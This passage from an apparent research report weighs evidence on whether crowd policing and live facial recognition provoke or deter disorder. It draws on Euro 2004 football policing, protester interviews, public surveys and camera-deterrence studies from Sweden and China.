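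The 1% figure covers the host cities, so it presumably leaves out the worst trouble of the tournament, two nights of rioting in Albufeira, a seaside resort that hosted no matches.

*Tackling football hooliganism* (Stott, Adang and colleagues, 2008) combined these observations with a survey of England fans and attributed the lack of disorder largely to the style of policing. The surveys and interviews suggested that fans thought the PSP were acting rightly, which researchers call perceived legitimacy. For *Variability in the collective behaviour of England fans at Euro2004* (2007), Stott, Adang and colleagues spoke to about 74 fans during the tournament and collected 102 online questionnaires, 39 before it and 63 afterwards. Beforehand, several people expected the police to treat all England fans as hooligans. Afterwards, one described "probably my best experience of police control at an England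 match abroad".

The team did not follow the same people through the tournament, so they can't show that anyone's views changed. The fans who filled in questionnaires may also have been friendlier to the police than those who didn't. Even so, the answers suggest that supporters noticed the difference in policing and cared about it.

### Lisbon and Albufeira

Stott, Adang and their colleagues also described two late-night incidents that started with crowds of similar size, one in a Lisbon square and the other outside two bars in Albufeira.

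| | Lisbon, 12 June 2004 | Albufeira, second night of rioting |
|---|---|---|
| England fans | 400 to 500, many of them drunk | About 400 |
| Police visible at first | About 15, in ordinary uniform | 12 from a riot squad, without protective gear |
| First trouble | Fans blocked a road, and one or two threw plastic glasses as police moved them | About 20 fans threw beer at some men filming them, then attacked a bar |
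| Police response | Detained two to four people, with a riot squad as back-up | Baton-charged the attackers, then the rest of the crowd |
| Other fans | One challenged a group heading for the police, and the group stopped | Many criticised the attackers but did not step in, and some joined the fight |
| Outcome | The square calmed down and police reduced their numbers | Fighting spread |

About the same number of officers were on view at the start in both places, so the crucial difference seems to be what the police did next. In Lisbon they used force on a few people and left the others alone. In Albufeira they knocked a fan to the ground with a baton while he was swearing about the idiots who had attacked the bar.

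Fans started the violence in Albufeira that night by attacking the bar, but police seem to have widened it by hitting people who had nothing to do with the attack. It is less clear how the previous night's trouble started. The GNR said a crowd attacked officers passing through it, while a doorman said police had ordered a bar to close, which pushed the drinkers onto a road where cars were still driving.

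Self-regulation also worked better in Lisbon than in Albufeira, where the fans who disapproved of the fighting only complained about it. Before England's match against Croatia, about 75 young Croatian men approached a square full of England fans, some of them covering their faces and collecting bottles. An England fan who considered himself and his friends hooligans asked the police to move the Croatians on "before the England boys sussed out what was going on". The police looked at the group, which soon dispersed. The fan might not have approached an officer he feared or despised, so friendly policing can also bring in information.

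### Weaknesses in the comparison

Researchers did not assign the styles of policing to the cities, and Lisbon and Albufeira also differed in other ways. Albufeira's trouble happened in the early hours on a narrow street of bars, and people who book a beach resort may differ from those who stay near the stadiums. Stott and colleagues saw no reason to think the two groups of fans differed. They have some support from fans they met in Lisbon who had earlier been in Albufeira. One said he respected the police in Lisbon, but that the force in Albufeira did not know what it was doing.

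The researchers also had a stake in the result. Adang writes that nobody who gathered the data at Euro 2000 helped plan or run the policing, though he worked for the academy that trained the Dutch police. By 2004 he and Stott had helped shape the plan they later evaluated. Times Higher Education (2004) mentioned Stott's advice to the Portuguese police as he left for the tournament. The Netherlands Police Academy's *How police can manage international soccer tournaments* nevertheless calls the evaluation "independent". Four of the eight observers recruited for the England matches were students at Portugal's police academy.

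Pearson and Stott disclose this partnership. Bias could have affected how observers judged an officer's friendliness, but it is unlikely to have hidden a riot in central Lisbon. Pearson and Stott also say that some Portuguese commanders already wanted a low-profile approach after seeing the Dutch police use it. A force keen enough to seek out researchers may also be better trained and led, and might have kept order with a different plan.

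The 1,896 samples are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent samples would be, because they came from only 14 matches and a square that is calm at six o'clock is likely to be calm at a quarter past. Comparing them with 2000 means comparing different countries, fixtures and crowds.

### Did banning orders keep the troublemakers at home?

Between the two tournaments, Britain changed its law on football banning orders, which are court orders that keep someone away from matches and can stop them going abroad when English teams play there. After the trouble in Belgium, Parliament allowed magistrates to ban a person without a conviction if the police could show that the person had contributed to violence or disorder.

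*Qualifying for Europe?* (Pearson, 2005) reports that 106 football banning orders were in force during Euro 2000 and 2,188 during Euro 2004, though Stott and Pearson put the 2004 figure at 2,403. Over the same period, arrests of England fans fell from 965 to 53. The Home Office and the Football Association had already credited the orders for the peaceful 2002 World Cup.

Pearson doubts that the orders made the difference. Police had identified only 30 of the 965 fans arrested in 2000 as suspected hooligans, so banning every suspect would have left the other 935 free to travel. He also found no evidence that the 30 had started the trouble. But a few troublemakers can be enough to set off the escalation that the ESIM describes, and keeping them at home would remove that trigger. The orders may also have made other fans more careful, since anyone caught fighting now risked missing years of football.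 No study of the tournament separated that effect from the effect of the policing.

Stott and Pearson accept part of this. They say banning orders can help in the short term by stopping some people from starting trouble, and may discourage foreign police from sending in riot squads too early. If so, the orders could have helped make low-profile policing possible, which makes the two explanations harder to separate than either side suggests.

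English orders can't explain everything about Euro 2004, because they did not apply to fans of other countries, whose behaviour also counted towards the 1% figure. Some other governments stopped known hooligans from travelling too, according to the Netherlands Police Academy, but hooligans from several countries still reached Portugal.

Pearson and Stott's main reply to the sceptics is that England fans rioted in Albufeira on two consecutive nights. They argue that these riots are hard to explain if the orders had kept hooligans away. If hooligans did cause the riots, they argue, it is hard to explain why the hooligans in the host cities didn't start any.

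Banning orders alone can't explain the peace in the cities, because the same orders covered England fans in Lisbon and in Albufeira, where there was trouble. This comparison is much weaker evidence against the claim that the orders helped to reduce trouble between 2000 and 2004. If they had kept away half of the people who might have started fights, and the PSP had dealt well with the other half, the cities would still have been quiet and there would still have been trouble where the policing was worse, as happened. The comparison makes policing style a likely cause of the calm, but it doesn't show how large the effect was.

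Later evidence from France fits the same pattern. At Euro 2016, England fans, Russia fans, local youths and police clashed seriously in Marseille. Officials feared the same or worse in the Lille area a few days later, but there was no large-scale trouble. A case study by the research organisation RAND gives the "high-intensity, reactive policing tactics" used in Marseille as one reason for the difference. It also gives several others, so, like the earlier comparisons, it can't isolate the effect of police tactics.

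### What the police changed

The police forces in these studies differed in how much force they displayed, how much they talked to fans, and how carefully they distinguished troublemakers from everyone else, which researchers usually call differentiation. All three tended to vary together, so the studies can't show which mattered most, though the Lisbon and Albufeira incidents suggest it was differentiation. No police force varied its use of cameras as part of the comparison.

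Low-profile policing still involved a lot of watching. Plain-clothes officers moved around Portuguese cities looking for trouble, and at Euro 2000 visiting police known as spotters identified fans from their own countries. Police can therefore monitor a crowd and keep it peaceful, at least when humans do the monitoring and most fans have little contact with them.

Adang sums up the Portuguese method as "You respond to behavior, not reputation." Live facial recognition (LFR) does nearly the opposite, because it picks people out for being on a watchlist, whatever they are doing. But an accurate alert could help officers approach one person and leave hundreds alone, and that kind of differentiation seems to have worked in Lisbon. Fans would have to see LFR as singling out individuals, which is less certain when police announce the cameras on signs than with plain-clothes officers, whom most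 people in the square probably never noticed.

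## Does being scanned feel like being treated as a suspect?

Live facial recognition (LFR) could provoke a crowd only if the people who notice it feel accused, and this is the weakest step in the argument. The crowds in the ESIM studies were reacting to batons, cordons and water cannon, whereas most people who pass an LFR camera have no contact with the police. Researchers have mostly studied whether people feel accused indirectly, through interviews with protesters about police filming, experiments on surveillance in general, and public surveys about LFR.

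### A check on everyone or a search for a few?

In May 2026, before the Met first used LFR in a protest operation, Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch objected that it meant "treating everybody as a potential suspect". His objection is reasonable. The software checks people because they turned up, whatever they are doing, and they can avoid it only by leaving or hiding their faces. Police can also impose the check on people who think it unnecessary, which is the kind of power imbalance the ESIM requires. By those standards, scanning a march is undifferentiated treatment, as a baton charge is.

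The counterargument is that a scan doesn't burden most people. Essex Police scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests, according to Statewatch, or about one arrest for every 18,800 scans. The students on Westminster Bridge united because police stopped them from doing something they thought they had a right to do, and a camera doesn't stop a march from reaching Parliament.

| | Baton charge or cordon | LFR scan |
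|---|---|---|
| Who does it affect? | Everyone within reach | Everyone who walks past the camera |
| Do people notice? | Yes | Only if they see the van or signs and know what they mean |
| Does it stop them doing what they came to do? | Usually | No, unless officers act on an alert |
| Do they go through it together? | Yes | Mostly one by one |

Checking everyone is clearly not enough, by itself, to make people feel accused. Automatic number plate recognition (ANPR) compares every passing number plate with a list, much as LFR does with faces. Yet Londoners who took part in the Police Foundation think tank's *Focus groups on policing and technology* (2026) regarded ANPR as targeted and had no concerns about it. The three groups, 36 people in all, were warier of LFR, which they found newer, more personal and harder to understand. One participant accepted that LFR was needed but said that "having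 a blanket use of it everywhere in the city isn't right".

If automatic number-plate recognition seems harmless mainly because people are used to it, live facial recognition may come to seem just as ordinary, and less likely to provoke anyone, as the cameras spread. But familiarity may not help much if people care more that the camera reads their face. The focus groups don't show which explanation is right, and their participants were not on their way to a protest or a match.

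### What German protesters thought of police cameras

Some of the most relevant research on crowds comes from Germany, where police routinely film demonstrations. National law allowed them to record an assembly only when there were real indications of a danger to public safety or order, but Ullrich (2012) argues in *Videoüberwachung von Demonstrationen* that officers often ignored that limit. He and his students at the University of Halle ran two group discussions with demonstrators.

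The first group saw filming without an obvious reason as a provocation. They described people losing their tempers, scuffling, and shouting at the officers with cameras. Someone whom police filmed unfairly might feel encouraged to cause trouble. Ullrich had wondered whether cameras would make protesters control themselves, but this group thought the police wanted self-restraint and that protesters should therefore resist it.

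The second group complained about similar filming but mostly felt confused and powerless. One woman said police had accused her of insulting state symbols, which she denied, and told her they had video evidence. Her lawyer advised her to plead guilty. Nobody produced the video in court, and she still didn't know whether it had ever existed.

The first discussion is about the closest this research comes to directly supporting the claim that cameras provoke conflict. But it was a single conversation in which people described their own reactions, and nobody compared demonstrations that police filmed with similar ones that they didn't. The cameras were also different from LFR. A protester can see an officer pointing a lens at her and shout at him, whereas an LFR camera on a mast points at a stretch of pavement.

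Many of the objections concerned how police used the cameras. In the second group, one person complained that officers had filmed a stationary rally where people were standing about, which implies that filming a livelier event might have been justified. Others were annoyed that police kept filming instead of stepping in when some demonstrators threw bottles at others. Ullrich concluded that they were scandalised less by the general suspicion than by the sense that the law did not justify the filming.

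Ullrich then worked with Philipp Knopp on a larger body of research, which included group discussions with left-wing, liberal and right-wing activists and with football fans. Participants saw police cameras as a deterrent, as repression, as protection or as normal. Their interpretation depended on what they thought of the state and the police, how much filming they had experienced, and whether they considered the event peaceful.

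These differences make it harder for cameras to unite a crowd. Protesters who think the police are filming to protect them don't share a grievance with those who think the police are filming to repress them. Some protesters adopted the police's ideas about who was a threat, which would tend to divide a crowd. Ullrich and Knopp's *Protesters’ Reactions to Video Surveillance of Demonstrations* reports that protesters usually adapted to the cameras, in ways that ranged from cooperating with the police to attacking the cameras.

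### Filming everyone and following a few

Valerie Aston interviewed about 30 people whom police had watched at British protests. Her interviewees described losing autonomy and a sense of who they were, and having trouble organising protests at all. Aston (2018), in *Conceptualising surveillance harms in the context of political protest*, contrasts their accounts with the view of the courts, which have generally held that openly filming a protest does not in itself interfere with anyone's right to privacy or assembly.

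These activists faced other kinds of monitoring besides cameras. Police reported adding the details of 1,745 protesters to a database after stopping and searching them at a climate camp at Kingsnorth in Kent. Campaigners said officers had taken names from bank cards they found during the searches. In 2013 The Guardian revealed that the Met held files on almost 9,000 people, many of them probably without a criminal record, in a database of "domestic extremism". People who know this history may not believe a police promise to delete a biometric template within moments.

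Hadjimatheou writes in *Surveillance, Democracy, and Protest in a Time of Climate Crisis* that police say they film protests to identify those who break the law, but tend to film everyone, including medics, journalists and legal observers. But the most vivid complaints she quotes from Aston's interviews are about officers picking out individuals. One activist said police shouted to him from vans and across crowds to make sure he knew they were watching. Another said officers would stop and search anyone who came up to her, so she warned people to keep away.

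Close attention of this kind can split a protest. One interviewee said the cameras gave the impression of "the militant people over there", and others then kept their distance. In the ESIM, police treatment instead turns people who had wanted nothing to do with the militants against the police. LFR might come closer to that pattern than an officer with a camera does, because the scanning doesn't single anyone out as dangerous. But it also gives most people much less to resent. Aston's interviewees were angry about officers who followed them and called out their names, and few people who walk past an LFR van experience anything like that. She also chose her interviewees because police had watched them, so the interviews can't show what everyone else on the march thought.

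### Whose camera is it?

If group identity shapes how people judge the police, it should also shape how they judge surveillance. O'Donnell, Jetten and Ryan (2010) tested this idea in two studies, reported in *Who is watching over you?* In the first, a survey about closed-circuit television (CCTV) in public places, people who identified more strongly with their city were less likely to think its cameras invaded their privacy, apparently because they were more likely to believe the cameras were there to keep people safe.

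In the second study, 139 people considered surveillance by either a small group they belonged to or a larger group that contained it. (Supporters of one club and football fans in general would be such a pair.) The researchers also varied which of the two memberships people had in mind. People thinking of themselves as members of the small group found its surveillance less invasive than the larger group's. When people thought of themselves as members of the larger group, it made no difference which group was watching.

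The same person might therefore react differently on different days. A woman who thinks of herself as a Londoner on her way to work may regard the Met as her own police force, but at a protest the next day she may think of herself mainly as a marcher and regard the police as outsiders. If so, her answer to a survey at home is a poor guide to her reaction in a crowd. This is an extrapolation, because participants only judged how invasive surveillance was, and nobody measured whether it made them angry or willing to confront anyone. The experiment may also understate the effect of a hostile watcher, because the "outsiders" were a larger group to which the participants also belonged.

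Sharing a group with the people watching does not make every kind of surveillance acceptable. *Watching over your own* (2010) reports two further experiments, with 80 and 84 participants. People normally saw a leader who shared their identity as more of a team member than one who didn't, but heavy surveillance removed this difference. In the second experiment, it also made people less willing to work for the group, partly because they felt it invaded their privacy.

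The surveillance in those experiments was unnecessary, which recalls the German complaints about filming a quiet rally. A team leader is very different from a police force, but the results suggest that police who get on well with a crowd could damage that relationship by scanning people for no apparent reason.

### Trust in the police

Surveys consistently find that people who trust the police are more willing to accept live facial recognition (LFR). In a London study in the *British Journal of Criminology*, Bradford, Yesberg and colleagues (2020) found that trust in the police and a belief in their legitimacy both predicted acceptance of the technology. Both, especially the belief in legitimacy, also seemed to ease worries about privacy. In a blog post about the research, Yesberg, Jackson and Bradford described this trust as a general belief that the police would "do the right thing".

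The Home Office found a similar pattern when it surveyed 3,920 people in England and Wales in January 2025. In *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), support for police use of the technology was 81% among people who trusted the police completely, 72% among those who trusted them somewhat, 46% among those who did not trust them very much, and 30% among those who did not trust them at all. Only 39% of this last group were opposed, so distrust often goes with indifference or doubt about the technology. These figures don't show that trust causes acceptance, because people who favour tough policing might be more inclined to both.

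Most of the public does not object in principle to scanning crowds. When the Home Office asked where live facial recognition would be acceptable, 81% chose airports, 68% large sporting events, 64% protests and 55% festivals and carnivals.

People can also support police use of facial recognition to find wanted criminals without trusting the police to use it well. Kay Ritchie and Katie Gray surveyed 1,001 people in England and Wales in January 2026 and published the results through the University of Reading. Almost 80% were comfortable with police using it to look for people on watchlists, about the same as in their 2020 survey, which covered the whole UK. But the share who trusted the police to use it responsibly had fallen from 63% to around 55%.

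The answers also depend on how researchers describe the technology. In *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology*, a 2021 paper, respondents supported searching for people who had committed a crime, but not searching for people "irrespective of whether they have committed a crime". Live facial recognition at a march could fit either description, because police scan everyone to find a few people.

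*Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* (McDonald, 2026) reports an Opinium poll of 2,000 adults in which 54% said live facial recognition (LFR) gave them a sense that "Big Brother" was constantly watching them. In the same poll, 54% agreed that people who had committed no crime should not worry about police using it, so at least 8% must have agreed with both statements. A person can therefore dislike surveillance without feeling under suspicion, and the provocation argument depends on people feeling under suspicion. A facial recognition company paid for the poll, although the results are not especially favourable to its product.

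These surveys mostly measure how people react to a description of scanning. Only about 120 people in the Home Office survey, or 3%, had learned from a police van that their local force used facial recognition. Most respondents also probably don't go on marches, so when they say that scanning protesters is acceptable, they are mostly talking about other people. In the Police Foundation's *Polling Headlines* (2026), 13% of Londoners had been to a protest in the past year, including 21% of those aged 18 to 24.

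### Differences between ethnic groups

Ethnic minorities have been warier of facial recognition since researchers first asked about it. *British public want restrictions on the use of facial recognition technology*, published by the Nuffield Foundation, reports a 2019 survey of 4,109 adults for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. In that survey, 46% of adults wanted the right to opt out, compared with 56% of people from minority ethnic groups.

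The Home Office found that Black respondents were more likely than others to oppose police use of facial recognition, and Asian respondents were more likely to say that police should never use live facial recognition to look for suspects. White respondents were more likely to accept it in every location the survey listed. The researchers warned that other factors may explain these differences better than ethnicity does.

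Trust in the police explains at most some of the gap, since 50% of white Londoners and 46% of ethnic minority Londoners trusted the Met in the Police Foundation's poll. The two groups differed more on what kind of policing they wanted. For example, 71% of white Londoners thought Britain was not tough enough on criminals, compared with 55% of ethnic minority Londoners. Ethnic minority Londoners were also more likely to say that the police had too much power (39%) than too little (32%), the reverse of the overall result.

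Political differences were much larger. Among Labour voters, 62% trusted the Met, compared with only 31% of Green voters, and 40% of Greens distrusted it. People choose their protests by their politics, so these differences might affect which crowds take offence. A climate march probably contains far more people who distrust the police than the street beside it, so marchers could see a scan as hostile where shoppers would ignore it.

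### When might a crowd take offence?

Much depends on how the crowd and the police got on before the cameras arrived. People who already regard the police as opponents can easily see the camera van as a hostile act, while people with no strong opinion will probably walk past it. Live facial recognition therefore seems more likely to make bad relations worse than to turn a friendly crowd hostile. This also makes it hard to test whether scanning provokes conflict, because a crowd that resents being scanned may have been close to conflict anyway.

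The effect of making cameras more visible is harder to predict. Signs and bright masts may offend people, but even participants in the Police Foundation's focus groups who didn't mind surveillance often wanted signs. The German protesters were uneasy partly because they could not tell when cameras were recording or what happened to the footage. Hiding the cameras would also be risky if people found out later. A sign that explains what police are looking for, and why they are looking for it at this event, would probably give less offence than one that only announces the cameras.

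Finally, people may compare their own crowd with others. Scanning everyone at a march treats the marchers equally, but it looks selective if police leave a rival march alone, a complaint some protesters have made in London. Airport passengers know that everybody goes through security, so they have little reason to take it personally. Football fans who face cameras that rugby fans don't might reasonably conclude that the police expect trouble from them in particular.

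On this reasoning, the risk is greatest when police openly scan a group that already distrusts them, give no convincing reason, and don't scan comparable groups. Even then, each person passes the camera more or less alone, so their irritation would probably need a trigger to become a shared grievance, such as a chant about the cameras or the sight of officers pulling someone out of the crowd after a false alert.

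## Do cameras deter crowd disorder?

People who resent the cameras may still behave better in front of them, because someone who thinks the police can identify him has a reason not to throw a bottle. This is the main argument against the claim that surveillance provokes disorder. Its supporters, unlike the other side, can cite a study of how real crowds behaved before and after cameras were introduced.

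### How deterrence is supposed to work

Deterrence theory treats an offence as a choice. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people commit fewer crimes when crime costs them more. Priks (2014), in *Do Surveillance Cameras Affect Unruly Behavior?*, adapted Becker's idea to cameras. In his model a person chooses how serious an offence to commit, c, so as to get the highest value of

u(c) − α · m(c, θ) · r.

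Here u(c) is what the person gains from the offence, m is the chance of detection and r is the punishment. How well the cameras cover the place is θ, and how much weight the person gives to the risk is α. Better coverage raises the chance of detection, especially for serious offences, so people offend less. They also offend less if the punishment is harsher or if they give the risk more weight.

The model may explain why cameras might work in one place and fail in another. They do little in a large park they only partly cover, or where nobody notices the signs. They also do little to stop someone too angry to care about the consequences, so Priks expects them to deter planned crimes such as pickpocketing more than fights.

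The provocation claim concerns a different part of the formula. If scanning makes people feel that the police have wronged them, confronting officers may become more satisfying or easier to justify, which would raise u. Deterrence and provocation could affect the same crowd at once, and measuring its behaviour would show only their net effect. Less trouble would mean that deterrence had the larger effect, but some people might still have felt provoked.

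### The Swedish stadium experiment

Authorities often install cameras where crime is already rising, which makes it hard to isolate the cameras' effect. Sweden's top football league largely avoided this problem. Before the 2000 season, the Swedish Football Association required every ground in the league to have cameras within two years. Officials told Priks that the aim was to catch up with European safety standards, not to respond to worse behaviour.

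Three grounds already had cameras. Most of the others got theirs between July 2000 and April 2001, in an order that depended largely on paperwork and suppliers. County authorities typically took 30 to 90 days to grant a permit, but Hammarby's ground in Stockholm waited 413 days. Stockholm's clubs got no financial help from the city, which delayed their applications, and the firms installing the cables and cameras had backlogs. These delays had little to do with how fans behaved, so Priks could treat the timing as close to random and compare each ground before and after it got cameras.

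The police ran the cameras, which were supposed to cover the whole arena, and reviewed the recordings when there were signs of trouble. Notices at the entrances and inside the grounds informed spectators about the cameras.

Priks measured unruliness using referees' match reports, which record how often spectators threw coins, bottles, lighters, firecrackers and other objects onto the pitch. Referees did not use the camera footage, so the cameras could not raise the count by catching more incidents. A senior police officer told him that the people throwing things were more likely to be ordinary supporters than violent hooligans. This makes the study more relevant to the provocation claim, which is about how ordinary members of a crowd behave.

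The data cover 1,273 games from 1999 to 2005, including 211 without cameras. Priks compared each ground before and after its cameras arrived and found about 0.16 fewer incidents per game afterwards, a fall of roughly 65%. The raw averages differ by only about a fifth, with 0.26 incidents per game without cameras and 0.21 with them, but they mix different grounds. For example, the matches between Stockholm's big clubs all took place at a ground that had cameras for the whole period, so they all count as games with cameras.

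Incidents fell at nine grounds, by well over half at eight of them. They stayed the same at one ground and rose at another, and two grounds with no recorded incidents before the cameras had a few afterwards. The estimated fall was about the same size when Priks looked only at the year before and after installation, or only at six games either side. With four or two games either side, there were too few matches to rule out chance.

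Priks also tested false installation dates three, six and nine rounds before the real ones and found no significant change, so incidents were probably not already falling. Cameras might also have attracted a calmer crowd, since around 37% of potential spectators in a 2005 Swedish telephone survey said they did not dare attend games because of hooliganism. But incidents per spectator fell too, so a change in crowd size does not explain the result.

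Games with cameras had an average of 25 officers and games without had 19, so extra police could have caused the fall instead. But Priks found no significant difference in police numbers when he compared games with and without cameras at the same ground, and his police contacts knew of no change in staffing.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Only about a dozen grounds switched from having no cameras to having them. When Priks allowed each ground its own long-term trend, the estimated fall grew to 0.27 incidents per game, slightly more than the average without cameras. Cameras can't prevent more incidents than there are, so the 65% figure is better read as a sign of a large reduction than as a precise estimate.

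### Did the trouble move outside?

Cameras might have pushed trouble out of the stands and into the streets, which criminologists call displacement. The stadium permits did not allow filming outside the grounds, so Priks could check this with police records of fights and of stones or bottles thrown at rival supporters or officers, mostly near the ground but sometimes elsewhere in town. Police recorded disorder at 8% of games before the cameras and 10% after, but the difference disappeared when he compared the same ground before and after it got cameras.

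In his 2008 working paper of the same title, Priks also checked reports of organised hooligan fights from Firman Boys, a violent group that supports the Stockholm club AIK, and again found no sign that trouble had moved.

The displacement test is also a rough test of provocation. Fans angry about the cameras could have taken it out on the police after the match, but there was no clear increase in disorder outside. This is evidence against the claim that cameras provoke disorder, though not very strong evidence. The margin of error is wide enough to include an increase of about a third. Police supplied no records for 2000, the year most grounds got their cameras, and the figures do not separate fights between fans from attacks on officers.

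### Why a protest may be different

Stadiums are unusually well suited to deterrence by camera. Thousands of people are in a small area, facing cameras that cover nearly all of it, and they have passed warning signs on the way in. Priks adds that throwing a coin at a referee takes more deliberation than a street fight, because nobody is hitting back. The throw may also bring the thrower's own club a fine of €11,000 to €27,000.

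Tickets, seats and bans probably help as well. Police who see someone throw a bottle from a seat may be able to find out who bought the ticket, and a fan who loves his club has a lot to lose from a stadium ban. A marcher has no ticket or seat to identify him, and he can put on a mask, move through the crowd or leave by a side street. A court also can't easily ban him from something he does regularly and would miss.

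The Swedish fans mostly aimed at players and referees, and the cameras didn't interfere with what they had come to do. Stadium cameras may deter individual misbehaviour without affecting the kind of dispute that set off the trouble on Westminster Bridge.

The consequences also fell on people who had misbehaved. Police filmed everyone but later used the recordings to find whoever threw the bottle, whereas live facial recognition (LFR) checks faces against a watchlist. The stadium study shows that an openly filmed crowd can become better behaved, but LFR might have different effects.

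### Streets and stations

Studies of cameras elsewhere are less encouraging about preventing fights. Alexandrie (2017), in *Surveillance cameras and crime*, reviewed seven studies that either randomised the cameras or used accidents of timing, as the Swedish stadium study did. That study is one of the seven. Another, Priks's *The Effects of Surveillance Cameras on Crime*, covers the Stockholm underground, where stations got cameras at different times between 2006 and 2008.

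| Setting | What fell | What did not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish football grounds | Objects thrown onto the pitch, by about 65% | Disorder outside the grounds |
| Stockholm underground, city centre | All crime, by about 25%; pickpocketing by 20% and robbery by 60% | Assaults and drug crime |
| Stockholm underground, suburbs | Nothing | Crime overall |
| San Francisco streets | Property crime, by 20% to 30% | Violent crime |
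| US commuter car parks | Nothing | Crime overall |

None of the seven studies found a fall in overall violent crime, assaults, homicides or sexual offences. Some found fewer robberies, but robbers usually plan what they do. This pattern is roughly what the deterrence model predicts, and it counts against the idea that cameras would calm a crowd fighting the police. Someone who brings stones to a march may well think about the cameras, but a person whose friend has just been hit with a baton probably won't.

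Cameras also seem to work better when people nearby can act on what they show. Priks suggests that cameras may have reduced crime at Stockholm's city-centre stations because guards and police could arrive quickly, though he could not rule out that it was because organised pickpockets mainly worked there. If the quick response was the reason, LFR should deter more than ordinary cameras because it alerts officers at once. But a quick response at a protest means sending officers into the crowd, which is when the ESIM predicts conflict.

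The evidence on whether cameras push crime elsewhere is mixed. About 15% of the crimes that cameras prevented in the Stockholm underground seem to have moved to the surrounding area. In a study from Uruguay, the streets next to the cameras became safer too, but crime rose elsewhere in the city by enough to cancel out the gain.

An older and larger review is less favourable to cameras. Welsh and Farrington pooled 41 studies in 2008 and found an average fall in crime of 16%, but most of the fall came from car parks, and there was no significant effect in other public places. Many of the studies compared areas with and without cameras that may have differed in other ways. Alexandrie thinks these studies may have underestimated the effect in city centres and on public transport, perhaps because police had put cameras where crime was rising, and perhaps because older cameras produced poorer pictures.

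His own review has weaknesses too. He chose its detailed inclusion rules after he had begun searching for studies, and it covers only seven. In *Economist* (2024), published by the Swedish research institute SNS, Priks put the usual fall in reported urban crime at 20% to 25% but said there were too few Swedish studies to draw general conclusions.

### Visible to the people with power

Crowd psychologists also have reasons to expect cameras to restrain people. Earlier work had shown that people who are anonymous within a group tend to follow its norms more closely. Spears and Postmes (2013), in *Group Identity, Social Influence and Collective Action Online*, distinguish this effect from the question of who can identify the group's members. A marcher may be a stranger to the police but well known to the friends beside him. If a powerful opponent can't identify the members of a group, they can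 follow its norms without fear of punishment.

Reicher and Levine (1994), in *Deindividuation, power relations between groups and the expression of social identity*, tested this idea using the relationship between university students and staff. Spears and Postmes describe three kinds of behaviour in this line of research:

- **Missing an occasional lecture**, which both students and staff accepted.
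- **Copying from another student's essay**, which students accepted but staff would punish.
- **Cheating in an exam**, which neither group accepted.

Students were less willing to support things like copying when staff could identify them. Anonymity did not make them approve of cheating in exams, which their own group rejected. So being identifiable matters most for acts that the group approves of and the authorities punish.

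Most marchers at the poll tax demonstration opposed violence at first, so cameras could have added little restraint. Later, when many had come to accept fighting back, fear of identification was one of the few things that might still have held them back. The theoretical tradition that explains why crowds turn on the police therefore also suggests that cameras could limit the violence that follows, which complicates the claim that surveillance provokes conflict.

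The effect is not always clear, however. In Reicher and Levine (1994), *On the consequences of deindividuation manipulations for the strategic communication of the self*, 102 physical education students answered questions, and their tutors could identify some of them but not others. Identifiable students were less likely to express views that their tutors would punish, but the difference was not statistically significant. They were significantly more likely to express views that set them apart from the tutors and carried no penalty. Reicher and Levine thought the students were using safe statements to show loyalty to their group.

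A crowd under surveillance might throw fewer bottles but chant more loudly against the police. Judged by arrests, the surveillance would seem to have worked, even though the crowd's sense of "us against them" might have grown. Klein, Spears and Reicher argue more generally in *Social Identity Performance* that people can use an audience to strengthen their group or persuade others to act.

Whether people in a crowd can see one another also matters. Reicher, Levine and Gordijn (1998), in *More on deindividuation, power relations between groups*, expected members to be bolder when they can see who will support them. In their first experiment, however, opponents of fox hunting were less willing to endorse disrupting a hunt when they were more visible to one another. The researchers suspected that participants were resisting the experimenters' portrayal of them as disruptive, and a second experiment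 gave similar results. In the third, which was openly about students and staff, students who were more visible to one another were more willing to endorse things that staff would punish.

People on a march are visible both to police cameras and to each other. The cameras give them a reason to hold back, while the crowd around them may give them courage. We can't tell from these experiments which effect is stronger, because participants mostly said what they would support and nobody had to do anything risky. A tutor who knows a student's name is also a more obvious threat than a camera on a mast.

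How threatening a facial recognition camera seems depends on what people think the police will do with its data. A first-time bottle thrower who trusts the police to delete his face template has less reason to fear the camera than one who expects them to search the footage later. So when police reassure peaceful marchers about privacy, they may weaken the deterrent for anyone not already on the watchlist.

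### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The largest study linking facial recognition to unrest covers China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined 9,267 reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. In 28,023 of those contracts, police and other public security bodies bought from facial recognition companies.

The researchers first found that a rise of one standard deviation in a prefecture's unrest led its police to buy about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. (A prefecture is an administrative area below a province.) This makes it hard to tell what effect the technology has, because the places with the most of it are also the most prone to protest.

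To get around this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. Protests tend to break out in several places at once, and on those days local conditions such as thunder, wind and rain affect whether people in a given city join in. The team identified which conditions, combined with unrest elsewhere in China, best predicted local unrest. They then tested whether weather that favoured unrest had less effect in places whose police had already bought more facial recognition.

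A one-standard-deviation increase in past police purchases of facial recognition reduced how much weather that favours unrest increased it by about a quarter. When police had built up both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, the weather's effect fell by about half. Cameras alone made no difference, which suggests that recognising people mattered more than filming them.

Two checks support the result. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run or technologically advanced local governments. Past unrest didn't explain it either. But police chose how much to buy, and the main estimate for facial recognition on its own was only narrowly statistically significant.

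In average weather, prefectures that had built up more of both facial recognition and cameras tended to have more unrest. They had less only when the weather clearly favoured unrest. This pattern could arise if surveillance provoked people, but also if officials bought equipment after unrest that then continued. The weather method was not designed to separate these explanations.

Even a clear fall in unrest would not show that surveillance provoked nobody. About a quarter of the events were protests, and peaceful protests counted as unrest just as riots did. The rest were demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as a threat to boycott. Much of the fall was therefore in people speaking up.

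Martin Beraja, quoted in Democracy Digest, said the technology seemed "effective in chilling unrest". That is plausible, but deterring protest can also remove evidence that surveillance provokes people. If they stay at home because they fear identification, there is no crowd to provoke, however angry they are.

Chinese police can also threaten much more than a fine for throwing a coin. Beraja and colleagues say local governments appear to use facial recognition to identify new faces at protests and to follow suspicious people in their daily lives. A protester who walks past an LFR van in London faces far less risk. Even if the Chinese figures are right, then, British police should not expect the same deterrent effect.

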